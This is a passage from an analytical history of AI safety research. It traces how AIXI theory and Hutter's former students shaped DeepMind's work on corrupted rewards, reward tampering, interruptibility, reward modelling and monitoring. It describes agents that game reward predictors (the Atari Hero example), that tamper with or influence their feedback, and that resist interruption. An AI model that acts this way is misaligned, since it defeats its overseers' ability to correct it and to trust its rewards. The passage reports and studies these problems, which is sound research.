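The corrupted-reward theorems of 2017 are the clearest case of direct influence because Everitt and Hutter proved them with three DeepMind employees, Orseau, Legg and Victoria Krakovna. Krakovna co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* later that year with seven others, four of whom had worked on AIXI (Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg). Everitt and Legg also helped to write the REALab papers, which tested decoupled feedback with deep-learning agents.

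The table lists five ideas that appear both in the theory and in DeepMind's later work.

| Idea | Earlier theory | Later DeepMind work | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward an agent sees may be false | Ring and Orseau's delusion box (2011), the corrupted-reward theorems (2017) | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | Orseau and Everitt worked on both |
| An agent may gain by tampering | Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning (2016) | Causal diagrams (2019), REALab (2020) | Everitt worked on all three |
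| An agent should not learn to resist interruption | Orseau and Armstrong's theorems (2016) | The off-switch gridworld (2017) | Orseau worked on both |
| An agent should learn what its reward ought to be | Dewey's value learner (2011) | The reward-modeling agenda (2018) | Similar aim, different method |
| A short horizon removes some reasons to seek control | Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's BoMAI (2019) | MONA (2025) | Similar idea, and MONA uses causal diagrams |

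Shared authors are strong evidence for the first three. For learned rewards and short horizons, the main ideas had other sources as well.

In their 2018 literature review, Everitt and colleagues turned the theorem about ideal agents that preserve their goals into three conditions that one can check for an ordinary learning algorithm. The agent must judge possible futures by its present utility function, it must predict how a modification would change its later behaviour, and the reward function must not favour modification. Model-free agents fail the first condition, and Q-learning fails the second. The third can fail when the agent learns its reward function.

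### Other sources of the same ideas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, set out problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning systems. A diagram in the review by Everitt and colleagues connects that paper's list of problems with those of DeepMind, the Australian National University, MIRI and other groups. DeepMind's list, taken from the gridworlds, has eight entries. Three of them (safe exploration, distributional shift and negative side effects) have the same names in the *Concrete Problems* list, but only one, self-modification, has the same name in the Australian list.

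The labels are rough evidence, since DeepMind's "reward gaming" overlaps with "reward corruption", which appears on both of the other lists. Everitt and colleagues also had to infer the Australian list from recent papers, because the group had never published an agenda. Still, Everitt and Hutter had no reason to understate their own university's influence, and their diagram suggests that *Concrete Problems* influenced DeepMind's choice of problems at least as much as the AIXI work did.

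The same mixture appears in *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), a post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team that divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification includes the gap between what designers want and the objective they write down, which is close to the difference between true and observed reward. Assurance includes interruptibility. But the three categories would suit any engineered system and do not depend on Hutter's framework.

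Research on interruptibility also drew on earlier work at MIRI and Oxford. In 2015, Soares and others had posed the broader problem of corrigibility, which is whether an agent will cooperate when people try to correct a mistake in its design. Armstrong worked on changing an agent's reward so that the agent would be indifferent to events such as shutdown. The paper on interruptions combined this work with Orseau's knowledge of reinforcement learning, so both groups share credit for the idea.

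MIRI, another source of these ideas, also had ties to Hutter's group. Legg noted in 2008 that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, followed the work on AIXI and included one of Hutter's papers in its core reading. Leike later worked with MIRI researchers on the grain of truth problem. Ideas passed between these groups in both directions, and it is often impossible to say which group had an idea first.

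The work on learned rewards owes most to Paul Christiano. He was first author on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which he wrote with Leike, Legg, Amodei and others from OpenAI and DeepMind. As Leike described the method to Wiblin, a person watches pairs of short video clips and says which clip is better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to predict these judgments, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the predicted reward. The researchers used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify in a formula.

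Dewey also wanted an agent to learn its utility function from evidence, but his agent needed a prior over utility functions and a rule for updating it. Christiano and his co-authors needed only a network and human judgments. The following year, Leike, Everitt, Legg and others built their reward modeling agenda around this approach.

Experiments with the method led to advice that is in tension with the theory. In the Atari game Hero, an agent scores points by shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, fire, and turn so that the shot went the other way. The reward predictor rewarded each shot as a hit, although the spider survived. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that such loopholes appear when people stop giving feedback during training, and that continued feedback closes them. But in their literature review, Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent that learns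 its reward function while acting may have an incentive to influence the data it learns from.

The Hero agent exploited a mistake in the predictor without affecting the person who gave the feedback, while the theory concerns an agent that can affect that person. Leike's advice was reasonable for an Atari player, which could not manipulate the person comparing video clips. The warning matters more for a language model that talks to its supervisors.

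Krakovna's work on specification gaming, where a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended, also relies mostly on observed cases. She collected many examples and discussed them in a 2020 post with Everitt, Leike, Legg and other DeepMind colleagues. The CoastRunners boat example came from OpenAI, and other writers had made earlier collections. People could notice such failures without AIXI theory, but the theory helped to explain why they might persist in more capable systems.

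Short horizons have a similar history. Christiano had suggested in 2014, five years before BoMAI, that an agent should seek approval for its actions instead of pursuing a goal. MONA combines approval with a short horizon. The MONA researchers did not come from Hutter's group, but they took the causal diagram from Everitt's work.

### Why Leike turned to experiments

Leike is the best source on what failed to carry over, because he wrote a thesis on AIXI and then led one of DeepMind's safety teams. He told the Future of Life Institute that AIXI remained useful as a rough picture of an advanced agent, which learns a model of the world and plans with it. He thought his mistake had been "getting lost in some of the technical details", which matter for publishing papers but are of little use for understanding real systems.

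Part of his reason was the success of deep reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Atari-playing program and AlphaGo convinced him that the approach was promising, but his existing tools did not fit it. In the general setting he had studied, without episodes or a fully visible state, he could prove that an agent would eventually do well but not how much experience it would need. Theorists do have bounds on the experience needed for small problems in which a program can store a separate value for each state. When a program must instead estimate values with a formula, even a linear one, learning can fail in an environment with only two states, and deep networks make the mathematics even harder.

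At the same time, researchers had working agents they could experiment on. Leike told Wiblin in 2018 that people should still try theoretical methods, but that progress seemed harder to him that way, and that few researchers had yet tried experiments.

By 2019 he had also come to think that safety researchers should work inside the project that builds general AI. He doubted that a theorist outside the project could supply the right change to an algorithm, and expected the solution to be a whole training procedure that combines many learned parts. This view favours reward modeling over designs like the pessimistic agent, whose safety comes from one change to the rule for choosing actions.

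When Leike gave this account, DeepMind's technical safety group had roughly three teams. One modelled the incentives of agents, continuing work that Everitt had begun with Hutter. Another studied how existing agents made decisions, which has no obvious source in AIXI theory. Leike, a former student of Hutter's, led the third, which worked on reward modelling using a method that came largely from Christiano. AIXI theory was therefore one influence among several, even when Hutter's former students were most prominent at DeepMind.

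### What DeepMind left aside

Mentors, pessimism and conservative imitation have had no comparable place in DeepMind's agenda, even though Hutter was already working there when he and Cohen published the pessimistic agent in 2020. DeepMind was also interested in the problem. Safe exploration was on its list in 2017, and Leike told Wiblin he wanted to know how an agent could explore an unfamiliar environment without doing anything irreversible.

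The literature review by Everitt and colleagues describes a practical alternative. In 2017, William Saunders and others trained a neural network to recognize and block catastrophic actions, using examples that a person had labelled. The network prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. Unlike a pessimistic agent with a mentor, it offered no guarantee about dangers that nobody had labelled. But it could work with an ordinary deep-learning agent, which might otherwise make about a million catastrophic mistakes during training.

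No one at DeepMind seems to have publicly explained why the company did not pursue mentors and pessimism, so the reasons have to be inferred from remarks on related designs. Leike valued reward modeling because it could produce something like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which no human player would have made. He told the Future of Life Institute that imitation could not produce such a move. This objection applies directly to the conservative imitator, but less to Mentee and the pessimistic agent, which can do better than their mentors. A very pessimistic agent, though, would rarely risk an unprecedented move.

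*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's 2025 agenda, which Everitt and Legg co-wrote, offers a second clue. It rejects quantilization as too restrictive, an objection that also applies to pessimism. It relies on two measures that don't require a list of hypotheses containing the truth: better human oversight during training, with help from AI systems, and monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned.

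Another possible explanation is that ideas spread mainly with the people who worked on them. Orseau, Everitt and Leike took their subjects to DeepMind, while Cohen, who led the work on pessimism and imitation, continued it with Bengio and Russell, and parts of it now appear in LawZero's plans. However, researchers also choose employers who like their ideas, so these careers may partly reflect which ideas already suited deep learning. Hutter is an exception, as he worked on both lines of research and joined DeepMind. He still sees the theory as a route to safety, and his website lists a 2024 keynote entitled "ASI Safety via AIXI".

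### AIXI in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI* has 14 authors, including Legg, Hutter, Orseau and Cole Wyeth. Wyeth worked on it while at DeepMind. The report is mainly about how AI might develop after it reaches the human level, and it uses AIXI as the upper end of the scale of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter measure to explain what it means for one system to be more generally intelligent than another, but they do not apply it literally because it cannot be computed.

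They acknowledge that AIXI gives no recipe for an efficient program, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine. They also say that universal AI theory has arguably not been a main driver of modern AI. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. AIXI cannot treat itself or another AIXI as part of its environment, although they think the embedded theory of Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues has addressed this.

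They also concede that the choice of universal Turing machine may matter in practice. They suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a network on it to approximate universal prediction. This replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a choice of data. It could help with dogmatic priors, because the data would include the results of actions that other people or systems had tried. But Genewein and colleagues note elsewhere that watching others act may not be enough to learn the effects of one's own actions.

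They see a closer connection with today's systems than Leike did in 2019. Training a large network to predict text from the internet can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, because a good predictor is also a good compressor of data. Following AIXI's definition, the next step would be to add explicit search and planning to the predictor. They take this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that present methods could go far, but they say current models are clearly weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

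This comparison of capabilities also matters for safety. If developers add planning for long-term reward to a strong general predictor, the result will be more like the agents whose incentives Ring, Orseau, Everitt and Hutter analysed, and the arguments about delusion boxes and tampering will apply to it more directly. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning have already learned to plan this way implicitly.
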